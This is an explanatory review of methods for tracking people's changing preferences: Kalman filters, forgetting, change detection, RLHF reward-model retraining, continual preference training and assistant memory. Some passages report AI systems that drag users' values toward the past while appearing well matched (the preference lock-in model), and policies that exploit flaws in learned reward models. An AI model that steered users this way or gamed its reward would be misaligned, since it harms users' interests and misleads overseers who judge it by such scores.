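The alternative is to assume that the reward takes a small random step before each rating. Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2024), in *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments*, describe many ways of learning in a changing world as variations on one scheme. In this version, the learner adds a little variance to its posterior in every round, before it looks at the new observation. For a single reward, let P be the variance of the current estimate, q the variance of the random step and R the variance of the noise in a rating. Each round has three steps:

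1. Add the uncertainty from the step: P′ = P + q
2. Calculate the weight of the new rating: K = P′ / (P′ + R)
3. Update the estimate and its variance: m ← m + K × (y − m), and P ← (1 − K) × P′

This is the Kalman filter, which engineers have used since the 1960s to track moving objects. With q = 0 it reduces to the plain average. With q above zero, each rating removes some uncertainty and each step adds some back, until the two balance. Setting P to the same value before and after a full round gives

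P′² − qP′ − qR = 0, so P′ = [q + √(q² + 4qR)] / 2

With R = 1 and q = 0.01, P′ is about 0.105 and K is about 0.095. Each new rating therefore moves the estimate about 9.5% of the way toward that rating, whether it is the 100th or the 10,000th. The variance after each update also settles at about 0.095, so the standard deviation never falls below about 0.31. This remaining uncertainty keeps the assistant open to new evidence and gives it a lasting reason to defer to people.

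If the reward jumps by one point after 100 ratings, each later rating removes 9.5% of the filter's remaining error. Seven ratings halve the error, compared with 100 for the fixed-reward learner. But if the reward never changes, the filter keeps adjusting to noise. Its mean squared error stays near K/(2 − K), or 0.05, while the error of the plain average falls to 0.01 after 100 ratings and keeps falling.

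The designer has to choose q, and it helps to work out how much observable change a value implies. With a step variance of 0.01, the family's reward typically drifts by about one point over 100 dinners, as much as the noise in a single rating. When q is small compared with R, the weight K is close to √(q/R), so guessing q four times too high roughly doubles the weight of each rating. Duran-Martin and colleagues tuned such settings on an initial stretch of data before running their methods on the rest, which works if the data change about as much in both parts.

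*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* lists two restrictive assumptions of earlier methods: that a person's rewards change in random steps, and that the number of distinct periods they fall into is known in advance. A family's rewards can change abruptly, for example when a child moves out. However, a learner that gives new evidence a constant weight can follow a reward without a correct model of how it changes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) keeps its step size constant for this reason, and analyses how well the method tracks a reward that jumps between values following a random process unknown to the algorithm.

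The designer must also decide what the assistant should assume as old evidence fades. The filter above keeps its last estimate and becomes less sure of it. Duran-Martin and colleagues also describe a version that moves both the estimate and its variance back towards the original prior. When a family returns from six months abroad, the filter still starts from their old tastes, while the other version treats them more like an average household. The filter seems better for a family with unusual but stable tastes. Reverting to the prior seems better if acting on old preferences could do harm, as with a diet that a doctor prescribed for a few weeks.

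### Windows, discounts and resets

A designer can get similar behaviour without a filter. A *sliding window* uses only the latest observations and weights them equally. *Exponential forgetting* multiplies the weight of all old evidence by a constant, such as 0.905, whenever a new observation arrives. In this example, exponential forgetting gives the same estimate as the filter once the filter's weight has settled. A window of 20 ratings is a fair comparison because it has the same error as the filter when nothing changes.

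| Method | Mean squared error, reward never changes | Mean squared error, reward drifts (q = 0.01) | Ratings to halve the error after a jump | Error left 20 ratings after a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 100 ratings | 0.01 | 0.34 | 100 | 83% |
| Sliding window of 20 ratings | 0.05 | 0.11 | 10 | 0% |
| Filter, or exponential forgetting at 0.905 | 0.05 | 0.095 | 7 | 14% |

Exponential forgetting is better for slow drift because it gives the most weight to the newest rating, which is the most informative about the current reward. After a jump, it also recovers faster at first, but the window recovers fully sooner because it has dropped all the old evidence after exactly 20 ratings. The window has to store those 20 ratings, while exponential forgetting stores only the current estimate.

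Unlike those two methods, *change detection* checks whether anything has changed, usually by tracking the *run length*, the number of observations since the last change. For each possible run length, the learner keeps a separate estimate based only on the evidence since then, and a probability that this run length is correct. The designer sets a *hazard rate*, the chance of a change before any given observation. When the evidence favours a run length of zero, the learner starts again from its prior.

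Suppose the hazard rate is 1%, the prior for the reward has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, and the assistant's estimate after 100 ratings is 0. The reward then jumps to 3, and for simplicity every new rating is exactly 3. The first new rating is about 17 times as likely if the reward has changed, which raises the probability of a change from 1% to 15%. The second raises it to 91%. The assistant can then discard the old ratings and estimate the reward from the new ones. After the same two ratings, the filter would still have 82% of its error.

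Detection is much slower for small changes. If the reward jumps to 1 instead, the first new rating fits the old estimate better than a fresh start, and a change becomes the more probable explanation only after about 14 ratings. The filter would have halved its error after seven. A high hazard rate speeds up detection but makes mistakes more damaging. At a hazard rate of 10%, a single rating of 3 gives a 66% probability of a change, so one especially good dinner could wipe out most of the influence of a hundred ordinary ones.

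Change detection therefore suits large, rare and sudden changes, such as a move to a new city or a diagnosis of coeliac disease, while exponential forgetting suits gradual ones, such as a family's tastes shifting a little every month. Duran-Martin and colleagues sort the methods in much the same way, but one of their experiments shows an exception. They predicted electricity demand an hour ahead, using about 32,000 observations from before and after the start of the Covid pandemic. Demand changed abruptly around 7 March 2020. The filter that adds variance in every round was one of the two quickest methods to adapt, and it did better than one that resets to its prior. The other was a hybrid that drifts part of the way back to the prior when a change seems possible and resets fully when it seems likely. A reset discards whatever is still useful in the old estimate, so it can do worse than steady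 forgetting even after a sudden change.

Some changes reverse, as when a parent works from home in winter and returns to the office in spring. A learner can estimate which past observations come from conditions like the current ones, even if they aren't consecutive, so it can reuse last winter's evidence when winter returns. This takes far more computation, because the number of ways to divide up the past doubles with every observation, so designers usually keep only a few of the most probable divisions.

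The same choices arise when a developer trains language models on people's judgements. *Controllable AI* (2026) cites work on preferences that drift over time, in which giving old comparisons exponentially less weight kept the total loss bounded. The same drift worsened the performance of direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Controllable AI* adds that the usual safeguard in such training, a penalty for moving too far from a trusted earlier model, limits how much the model changes but doesn't correct an outdated reward.

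### Forgetting only what has changed

All of these methods forget evidence according to its age, even if it still holds. For example, a parent with a nut allergy who takes up cooking is still allergic to nuts. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) is designed to forget only the preferences that are out of date. The system chooses which of four language-model answers to show a user and learns only from that user's rating of the chosen answer. It represents each answer, for each user, by 128 features and keeps a matrix of its uncertainty in each direction of the feature space. Ordinary updates can only reduce this uncertainty, but PEARL also allows it to increase again.

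After each rating, PEARL compares its prediction error with that user's recent average error. If the new error is larger, it adds uncertainty along the features g of the answer that caused the surprise:

uncertainty matrix ← uncertainty matrix + η × error² × g gᵀ

The constant η sets how strongly the system reacts, and a cap keeps it from becoming less certain than it was before seeing any data. If a user who liked short answers starts to prefer long ones, the system becomes unsure about length and tries different lengths again, but it stays confident that the user cares about accuracy. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy calculate that if only five of the 128 directions change, forgetting everything at the same rate adds roughly 25 times as much uncertainty as necessary.

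They tested PEARL on 1,500 people's ratings of answers from 21 language models. To simulate drift, they trained a model on part of the data and then inverted some users' ratings, so that their favourite answers became their least favourite. With half of the users inverted, PEARL reached an average rating of 0.641 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the selective forgetting step it reached 0.616, and the best sliding window reached 0.560, barely above the 0.542 for choosing at random. Slow exponential forgetting did no better than PEARL without the selective step, and fast exponential forgetting scored about 0.06 below full PEARL. With three quarters of the users inverted, a model that stopped learning scored 0.480, which is worse than random. When nobody's ratings changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and a version of the network that always chose its best guess scored 0.684, so the ability to forget barely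 lowered the rating.

The test is stronger evidence for updating than for selective forgetting within one person. Inverting a user's ratings reverses all their tastes at once, which rarely happens with real people, and no simulated user changed one taste while keeping the others. PEARL's advantage may come mainly from identifying which users changed and forgetting old evidence about them, rather than from identifying which of a user's tastes changed.

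When a robot shares a task with a person, old evidence can become misleading within minutes because the person can change goals that quickly. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot that helps a person cook without being told what the dish is. If the person switches from a salad to a stew, the chopped vegetables are still useful evidence, but the salad dressing isn't. A learner that uses only the last few actions ignores the vegetables, while one that uses every past action is misled by the dressing.

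The robot has a list of possible recipes and many possible orders of steps for each. It tracks several subsets of the person's past actions, each a guess about which actions still matter. As long as at least one subset fits a recipe, it assumes the goal may be the same. When none fits, it infers that the person has changed their mind. It then searches for past actions that could belong to the new dish. It drops the actions that appear in the fewest recipes first and stops when the remaining actions and the latest one fit a single recipe. It keeps up to three of these subsets because it can't be sure which is right.

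The robot also chooses actions that will make the person's next actions more informative. It looks three steps ahead and prefers actions that help with many of the recipes still possible, such as fetching yogurt when the dish could be a smoothie or a parfait. Since neither partner can repeat an action, the person is left with the steps that distinguish the recipes.

Ghose and colleagues ran simulations with 30 recipes and all 870 ordered pairs of dishes. They used three kinds of cook: one who never switched dishes, one who switched once, and one who switched once and also made a mistake on 10% of steps. They compared their method with a Bayesian method designed for changing goals, which relies on a short history, and with two methods that choose actions to gather information but assume a fixed goal. When the cook switched, their method found the right goal sooner, stopped making wrong guesses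 earlier and needed few extra steps. When the cook never switched, both their method and the Bayesian method settled on the right goal about halfway through.

They also tried a physical robot, with one of the researchers as its partner. The researcher began a berry smoothie and then put yogurt into a glass instead of the blender. The new method soon detected the switch to a fruit parfait and helped by fetching oatmeal, while the Bayesian method didn't recover until the last step. The test shows that the method can run on a robot, but one session with a researcher is little evidence of how it would do with ordinary cooks.

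The method also depends heavily on its list of recipes. Someone cooking a dish that isn't on the list would seem to keep changing their mind, which is the missing-hypothesis problem again. The turn-taking is another restriction, because people in a real kitchen wait, repeat steps and do two things at once.

### What a learner can guarantee when wishes change every round

These experiments show how well particular methods handle particular changes, but a designer might also want a guarantee that holds for any sequence of changes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues look for one in their online assistance game, where the person's preference can change every round. The assistant responds to the person's action and then sees the size of the reward it shares with the person.

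Their measure of success is *assistance regret*, which compares what the pair earned with what it could have earned by using the best fixed pair of rules throughout. One rule tells the person how to act for each preference, and the other tells the assistant how to respond to each action. For a fraction α between 0 and 1,

regret = α × (reward of the best fixed pair of rules) − (reward actually earned)

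The best rules are fixed but can produce different behaviour every night. If taking out a saucepan always means "buy fresh pasta" and opening the freezer always means "order pizza", the same rules work for a family whose wishes change nightly. Assistance regret therefore measures how much the pair loses while working out a shared code, and a learner can keep this regret low without predicting what the family will want next.

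Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms for both players whose total regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per round shrinks like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that translates sequences of the person's actions into instructions for the assistant, total regret grows like T^(1/2), and halving the average takes four times as many rounds. No algorithm can improve on the T^(1/2) rate, up to logarithmic factors. It is unknown whether players can achieve that rate without agreeing on a code first.

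Setting how quickly each algorithm changes resembles choosing a forgetting rate. The person's algorithm rarely changes its strategy, and the assistant's algorithm adapts quickly whenever that strategy changes. If both changed quickly, each would be adapting to a strategy the other no longer used.

These rates hold for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, which means that in the long run the pair is guaranteed only about 63% of what the best rules would have earned, though it may do better. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, unless two classes of computational problem that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same. The difficulty comes from having few signals and many wishes. Suppose a family has three signals and 20 possible wishes. Each signal can trigger only one response, so the assistant must find the three responses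 that together satisfy the most wishes. This is the maximum coverage problem, for which 63% is the known limit of efficient approximation.

The guarantee assumes that the person follows a particular learning algorithm, which no family member does. It also assumes that the assistant sees the true reward after each round, while a real assistant would get at most a noisy signal of it.

The most important condition is that the sequence of preferences is fixed before the first round. The preferences can change in any way, but the changes can't depend on what the players do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show why with a game in which the assistant earns a point only by naming the person's current preference. Suppose there are three preferences and two signals. The players choose their strategies separately, so in any round each signal leads the assistant to name at most one preference with a probability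 above one half. At least one preference therefore has no reliable signal. An opponent who knows the history of play can always pick that preference, which limits the players to an average of half a point per round. In hindsight, a fixed code for the two most common preferences would have earned at least two thirds of a point per round. The players therefore fall at least a sixth of a point short per round, however long they play and however well they learn. Against the lower 63% standard, the same construction produces a permanent loss once there are five preferences and four signals.

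The guarantee requires that preferences not depend on the assistant's choices. If a family gets tired of pasta because the assistant keeps buying it, that condition is broken and the guarantee no longer applies. Learning may still be possible when preferences react in this way, because a family isn't an opponent trying to defeat its assistant.

### When the target responds to the tracker

Reactions can also work in the assistant's favour, at least as it would measure its own success, by making the person easier to predict. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a person whose values change partly in response to an assistant that is learning them. They represent values as points in a space with many dimensions. V is what the user values now, M is the assistant's estimate of V, and E is the environment, meaning the values that would serve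 the user best under current conditions. In each step,

M(t + 1) = (1 − λ) × M(t) + λ × V(t)

V(t + 1) = V(t) + α × [M(t) − V(t)] + w × [E(t) − V(t)]

The full model also pulls each user towards the average of their social contacts and adds small random changes. The equation for M applies exponential forgetting, with a default weight of λ = 0.1, close to the filter's 0.095. In the equation for V, the user learns from the environment at rate w (0.05 by default), and the assistant pulls the user towards its estimate, M, at rate α (0.1 by default). Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though in the equations it measures how much the assistant influences the user. Because M is an average of the user's past values, this influence always pulls the user towards those values.

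Suppose the environment moves at a constant speed v. After a while, the user and the assistant move at the same speed, each some distance behind. The assistant closes a fraction λ of its gap to the user in every step, so it can move at speed v only if that gap is v/λ. The user moves at speed v only if learning from the environment makes up for the assistant's pull as well:

v = w × (user's lag) − α × (v/λ)

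Solving for the lags behind the environment gives

user's lag = v × (α + λ) / (λw)

assistant's lag = v × (α + λ + w) / (λw)

With no influence from the assistant (α = 0), the user's lag is v/w, or 20 times the drift speed. At the default settings, the assistant's influence doubles this to 40 times the drift speed, and the assistant's own lag is 50 times the drift speed. This is *preference lock-in*, in which a system keeps people's preferences from changing by continuing to serve or reinforce them. The lock-in is partial here because the user's preferences still move as fast as the environment, but stay further behind it.

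The gap between the user and the assistant is v/λ, which doesn't depend on α, so an assistant that holds its user back matches them exactly as well as one that has no influence. A developer who checks only whether the assistant's estimate matches what users currently want would miss the drag. Users might not notice it either. In the model, the chance that someone uses the assistant depends only on how well it matches them, and at the default drift speed of 0.002 per step that chance is above 99%.

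The drag grows if the assistant also filters what its user hears about the world. In an extension of the model where half of what the user learns about the environment comes through the assistant's own estimate, the user's lag at the default settings rises from 40 to 90 times the drift speed. In another extension, the environment responds to what people value, as laws and institutions do. When assistants hold a population back, the environment then changes more slowly too, which Tomašev and colleagues call "double stagnation".

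They also simulated sudden shocks in populations of users with assistants. They first moved the environment by 0.8 units and counted the steps until the population's average benefit returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer when the assistants had more influence, and was slowest in populations with both strong influence (α above 0.25) and slow learning (λ below 0.1). In a more extreme test, they moved the environment by 1.5 units at step 30 of a 150-step run. The population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, but the population with α = 0.5 was still badly adapted at the end, and its members were still using their assistants.

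The second population, which Tomašev and colleagues describe as trapped, seems from their equations to have been recovering very slowly. They prove that the basic system always returns to equilibrium after a shock when all its rates are positive. Under these equations, a single user takes about 14 steps to cover half the distance back to equilibrium without an assistant, 25 steps at α = 0.1 and 80 steps at α = 0.5. At α = 0.5, more than a third of the distance would remain when the 150-step run ended. If another shock arrived before they recovered, the difference between a trap and a delay this long might not matter much to the people in the model.

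The model makes the strong assumptions that all users have an assistant, all assistants have the same settings, and values change in proportion to the gaps between V, M and E. The default rates are simulation choices rather than measurements of real users, so the doubling from 20 to 40 illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict the size of the effect. The modelled assistant also does nothing to help its user understand a changing world, such as explaining a new law or introducing a different point of view. Tomašev and colleagues prove that any increase in α makes the steady-state outcome worse, but this follows almost directly from assuming that the assistant's only influence is a pull towards the past.

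The most consequential assumption is that the environment defines which values are best adapted. Any change in E counts as progress, and a user who lags behind it counts as worse off. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this fails when the change is harmful, as when a society abandons protections for human rights. An assistant that slowed its users' adaptation to such a change might be protecting them. The equations don't distinguish harmful changes from beneficial ones, and doing so requires a view about which of a person's changing wishes should count.

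The proposed remedy has the same problem. Tomašev and colleagues let α fall when the user is far from the environment and rise again once the user has caught up. In their simulation, this alone wasn't enough, because the assistant's estimate stayed near the old values and pulled the user back when α recovered. Raising λ at the same time fixed this. But both adjustments depend on the distance between V and E, which a real assistant can't observe. Tomašev and colleagues say it would need a substitute signal.

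A designer could instead set λ high from the start, which requires no knowledge of E. At λ = 0.5, the user's lag falls from 40 to 24 times the drift speed, close to the 20 they would have alone. In the model this has no downside, because the assistant observes the user's values exactly. With noisy ratings like the family's and a reward that isn't changing, raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the mean squared error from about 0.05 to 0.33.

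## Keeping a language model's picture of its users up to date

Forgetting old evidence is fairly simple when an assistant's estimate of what a user wants is one number or a short list of features. A language model has billions of weights, and its developer can't pick out the few that encode one family's taste in dinners and adjust only those. The developer therefore has to choose where to record what people want, usually in a separate reward model, the assistant's own weights, written notes about each user, or examples in the prompt. Changing a reward model or the assistant's weights takes a training run, and the result usually serves many people. Notes and examples can describe one person and can change during a conversation.

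### Retraining the reward model

To keep a reward model current, a developer repeats the usual training recipe in rounds, with fresh answers from the *policy* (the language model in training). In the version in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each round has three steps:

1. The current policy writes two answers to a new prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. The developer adds this comparison to all the earlier ones and retrains the reward model on the full set.
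3. The developer trains the policy to score well on the new reward model, and the next round starts from the new policy.

Step 2 counts every comparison equally, so the reward model becomes as slow to change as the plain average of a family's ratings. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) lists Claude and the Llama models among the systems in which this kind of iterative training has proved effective. A round can last a day or a year, so we can't tell how old a company's current reward model is just from knowing that it trains this way.

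A reward model can also become inaccurate even if people's wishes stay the same. It learns from comparisons between answers by an early policy, and training then changes how the policy writes. The scores keep rising, but people find that the answers stop improving or get worse. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that collecting more comparisons of the early answers wouldn't solve this. If a reward model can't represent human judgement exactly, the version that best fits the early answers generally isn't the one that best fits the later answers.

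Their remedy reuses the old comparisons but gives more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to write. For a comparison between answers a and b,

weight = [new(a) × new(b)] / [old(a) × old(b)]

Here new(a) and old(a) are the probabilities that the new and old policies write answer a. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to write each of the two answers in a comparison, that comparison gets a weight of four.

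Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. They also penalised the policy for moving too far from where it was at the start of the current stage, instead of from the original model as is usual. They tested the method on a small language model that summarises Reddit posts, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. The model's summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% with ordinary training.

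The reweighting may explain only part of this gain. In a comparison with one run per method, ordinary training scored 59.6%, changing the penalty without retraining the reward model scored 67.5%, and the full method scored 71.7%. The weights also barely changed how much each comparison counted. Raw weights vary so much that the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, so a comparison a million times as likely under the new policy as under the old one counted only about 1% more. Reweighting also can't detect a change in people's wishes, because it reuses the old labels.

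Some developers refresh the reward model much more often. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that scores written critiques and is recalibrated at every training iteration, because the critiques change during training. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updates the policy and the reward model together for a similar reason. However, Ackermann and colleagues got better results by retraining after 100,000 samples than after 50,000 or 25,000. They suspect this is because the network that forecasts the policy's scores during training has to start again with each new reward model. Bahrpeyma's review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes the relationship between the speed of adaptation and the learner's stability as unresolved.

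A reward model may also work only for the policy that learned alongside it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this by freezing learned reward models and training new policies on them from scratch. In a simulated running task, they varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, keeping the number of comparisons the same. Longer training made the original policy better but the new policies worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a skilled policy mostly behaves well, so the comparisons contain little information about the mistakes an untrained policy makes.

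In a simpler task, the policy earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The original policy rarely left it, so the reward model had little data on the outer room and gave some places there a high reward by accident. Some new policies trained on this reward model earned almost none of the true reward, but averaging five reward models fixed this. These were small tasks with simulated preferences, and the remedies may not work for language models. But a developer who reuses an old reward model to train a new language model takes a similar risk.

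### Training the assistant on new preferences

A developer can also skip the reward model by using direct preference optimisation. Its loss for each pair of answers is

loss = −log σ(β × h)

h = log[π(preferred) / π(rejected)] − log[π_ref(preferred) / π_ref(rejected)]

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen reference copy, σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and β is a constant that the developer chooses. h measures how much more strongly the model in training favours the preferred answer than the frozen copy does, and the loss falls as h rises. Wu notes that methods like this are simpler and usually more stable than training a reward model, but leave less for a developer to reuse.

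To update the assistant, the developer continues training it on new pairs. The loss doesn't include the old pairs, so the assistant can lose preferences it learned earlier. In *COPR*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024) proposed an early method for preventing this, which they describe as the first work on continual learning for preference training. For each new prompt, they multiply the previous model's probability of each answer by exp(score / β), then rescale the results to get target probabilities that add up to 1. The scores come from people's ranking of the answers. With two answers, the better one gets +½ and the worse one −½. If the previous model found them equally likely and β is 1, the target for the better answer is 73%.

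The model then trains to match these targets. Zhang and colleagues also save 1% of the data from each earlier task and train the model to keep matching the original targets on that data. They tested the method on three tasks in turn: answering questions, summarising Reddit posts and writing positive film reviews. They measured forgetting as the average change in each earlier task's score from the end of training on that task to the end of all training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the change was +0.006 with COPR and −0.026 with direct preference optimisation, which also had 1% of the old data. But the change was −0.021 with a version of COPR that drew its scores from a bell curve instead of spacing them evenly, so the benefit depends heavily on a small design choice.

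COPR preserves old preferences whether or not people still hold them. If people have changed their minds, the developer has to find and remove the outdated examples from the saved 1%, because COPR doesn't identify them. COPR can also reduce the need for human labels by having the model rank new answers itself, based on what it learned from earlier labels. In one test, this scored 0.902 overall, compared with 0.897 when using human labels throughout. But developers can't use the model's own rankings to detect changes in people's preferences.

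Later work found that forgetting depends on which preferences the model learns and in what order. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on one objective and then another, using four datasets and both orders. They measured the share of test pairs on which the model favoured the preferred answer more strongly than the original model did, so the original model scores 50% by definition.

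| Training order | Dataset | Score on the earlier objective before the later training | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, then harmless | HH-RLHF | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| Harmless, then helpful | HH-RLHF | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| Verbose, then coherent | HelpSteer2 | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| Coherent, then verbose | HelpSteer2 | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| Helpful, then harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | 67.3% | 57.4% |
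| Harmless, then helpful | PKU-SafeRLHF | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| Follows instructions, then honest | UltraFeedback | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| Honest, then follows instructions | UltraFeedback | 82.4% | 84.1% |

In the worst case, training for harmlessness removed about two thirds of the model's earlier gains in helpfulness. Honesty and instruction-following reinforced each other. The very strong preference for harmless answers in PKU-SafeRLHF persisted through later training.

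Bhandari and colleagues checked whether the later training pushed the weights in the opposite direction from the earlier objective. In every case the two directions were almost perpendicular, so the model seems to lose old preferences as a side effect. This is weak evidence, because any two directions among millions of weights tend to be nearly perpendicular. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for preferences that don't conflict. One model learned three such preferences over 1,500 user interactions, 500 for each, and the earlier ones remained strong.

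### Keeping written notes on each user

An assistant can also keep notes about each user in plain text and look up the relevant ones before it acts. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, built a system of this kind called PAHF. It handles each request in four steps:

1. It searches its notes on the user for anything relevant.
2. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it, it asks the user a question and saves the answer.
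3. It acts.
4. If the user corrects it, a language model checks whether the correction contains information about the user's preferences. If so, PAHF rewrites the most similar note, or adds a new one if no existing note is similar enough.

In one example, a user called Kate likes Coke. The next day she is sleepy, and when the assistant brings her a Coke, she explains that she prefers tea when sleepy. Later she switches from tea to coffee, and the assistant learns this only when it brings her tea and she corrects it.

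Questions and corrections prevent different mistakes. Suppose a user's preference changes once, at a random point in a series of T tasks, and the notes always seem clear, so the assistant never asks. If it doesn't learn from corrections either, it can't know when the change happened. Liang and colleagues prove that such an assistant makes at least about T/4 mistakes on average, or 25 in 100 tasks. An assistant that updates after the first correction makes at most one mistake.

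When a task is ambiguous, each well-chosen question with m possible answers divides the chance of a mistake by at least m, so two questions with four answers each leave a chance of at most 1/16. With K changes of preference, a fraction γ of ambiguous tasks and k questions on each of them, the expected number of mistakes grows no faster than

K + γ × T × m^(−k)

The proof assumes that users answer truthfully and that a single correction reveals the right action.

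Liang and colleagues tested PAHF with 40 simulated users in a household robot task and 20 in an online shopping task. The assistant first learned each user's preferences and took a test without feedback. The researchers then reversed the preferences of the robot's users and reshuffled those of the shoppers. The assistant went through the original training requests again, with feedback based on the new preferences, and took another test without feedback. The table shows the share of test tasks that each version completed correctly.

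| Version | Robot, before the change | Robot, after the change | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Memory with questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Memory with corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Memory with both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

After the change, the robot that could only ask questions did worse than one with no memory. Its old notes made requests seem clear, so it rarely asked questions and kept acting on outdated preferences. Letting a robot that received corrections also ask questions made almost no difference to its score after the change, though the questions did reduce mistakes with new users. In the shopping task, the question-only version did much better after the change than the version with no memory, perhaps because the reshuffling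 left some old notes valid.

The scores before and after the change aren't directly comparable. The robot with no memory improved from 32.3% to 44.8% without learning anything, so the new preferences were probably easier to guess.

Rewriting a note after a single correction is an extreme form of fast forgetting. It works well in these tests because the changes are permanent and the simulated users reliably report mistakes. If a family corrected the assistant while a vegan guest was staying, PAHF might replace the note about what the family usually eats. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't explicitly handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback. A designer could reduce the damage by dating old notes and keeping them instead of overwriting them.

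Stale notes are a problem in commercial assistants too. The technology site Thurrott quotes OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT's earlier saved memories "often became stale" and could contradict each other. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a new system that revises memories automatically. In OpenAI's internal tests, the score for following users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, and the score for staying accurate over time from 52.2% to 75.1%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*.

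Android Authority repeats OpenAI's example of a user who plans a trip to Singapore in July. After the trip, ChatGPT changes its note to record that the user went. This is an easy case because the note includes a date. It is harder to know when to update a note that a family wants quick dinners, because the note doesn't indicate when that might change, for example if someone takes up cooking.

Claude's notes can change within a conversation. According to mythos.one, a personal website, the older version of Claude's memory refreshes its summary every 24 hours, while the current version updates individual entries during the chat. A Syracuse University guide says the update is immediate when a user explicitly asks Claude to remember something.

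Users can also correct the record. OpenAI's help page says that they can tell ChatGPT that a memory is outdated and see the sources behind a personalised answer, though possibly not all of them. Anthropic's help page says that Claude never adds conversations held while memory was paused to its memory, so a user could pause it for the week of the vegan guest. But these controls help only people who use them. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, memory is on by default for most individual plans, so Claude may keep notes on many people who never check them.

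### Inferring the reward from examples in the prompt

A model can also work out a person's preferences from examples each time it needs them. The developer trains the model once, on choices by many people. For a new person, the assistant puts some of their past choices in the prompt along with a new pair of options, and the model predicts which option they would choose. The weights stay the same, so the assistant keeps up with the person by adding recent examples and dropping old ones. Leaving old examples in can make the predictions much worse. The network that Sun and colleagues analyse averages the choices in the prompt, so if the person's preferences completely reversed, eight examples from before the change would roughly cancel eight from after it.

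The network's fixed linear map also causes lasting errors about some people, which Sun and colleagues correct by adding response times. They use a standard model from psychology in which evidence builds up while a person compares two options. The evidence starts at 0 and moves at an average rate d, the difference in reward between the options, with random noise on top. The person chooses one option when the evidence reaches ½ and the other when it reaches −½. If z is +1 or −1 depending on the choice, and t is the time it took, then

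average z = tanh(d/2)

average t = tanh(d/2) / (2d)

Dividing one by the other gives

d = ½ × (average z) / (average t)

For example, a person whose reward difference is 4 picks the better option 98.2% of the time, and a person whose difference is 8 picks it 99.97% of the time. Over 20 choices, both would usually pick it every time, so the choices alone couldn't distinguish them. But the person with the stronger preference decides about twice as fast, taking 0.06 units of time on average instead of 0.12. The ratio of choice to time is proportional to the reward difference, so the network's linear map can recover the reward.

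Sun and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on simulated people. For people unlike those in the training data, accuracy rose from 69.4% without response times to 87.5% with them. For people like those in the training data, it fell slightly, from 92.5% to 90.5%. They also used data from 42 real people choosing between pairs of foods. With 16 examples in the prompt, accuracy for unfamiliar people rose from 63.1% to 70.5%. With four examples, it rose from 58.1% to 60.5%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

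The theory requires averaging the response times of many people who share the same reward, while a household assistant may see each choice only once. A slow answer might also be due to an interruption, such as a phone call. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times can be hard to measure reliably in practice. Their tests also involve new people, not people whose preferences changed, so the results don't show how quickly the method would detect a change in a familiar user.

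### Testing an updated system

After every update, the developer should retest the preferences that people still hold, checking individual pairs of answers as well as the average. When Bhandari and colleagues trained a helpful model to be harmless on PKU-SafeRLHF, its average margin in favour of the more helpful answers rose from 0.62 to 1.23. But it favoured the more helpful answer more strongly than the original model did on only 57.4% of pairs, down from 67.3%. Large gains on some pairs raised the average despite losses on others.

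The developer also has to remove from the test any preferences that people have given up, or a system that updated correctly will appear to have forgotten something. For the family that has taken up cooking, the developer should keep the nut allergy in the test but remove the preference for quick dinners.

To test whether an assistant has learned a changed preference, the developer should use new requests and give no feedback during the test, as Liang and colleagues did. Otherwise the assistant could pass by repeating answers it was given as corrections. The developer should also test a version without memory, because that comparison showed that one robot did worse with its notes than with none. The test should also include temporary exceptions, which PAHF's tests lack, such as the vegan guest's visit.

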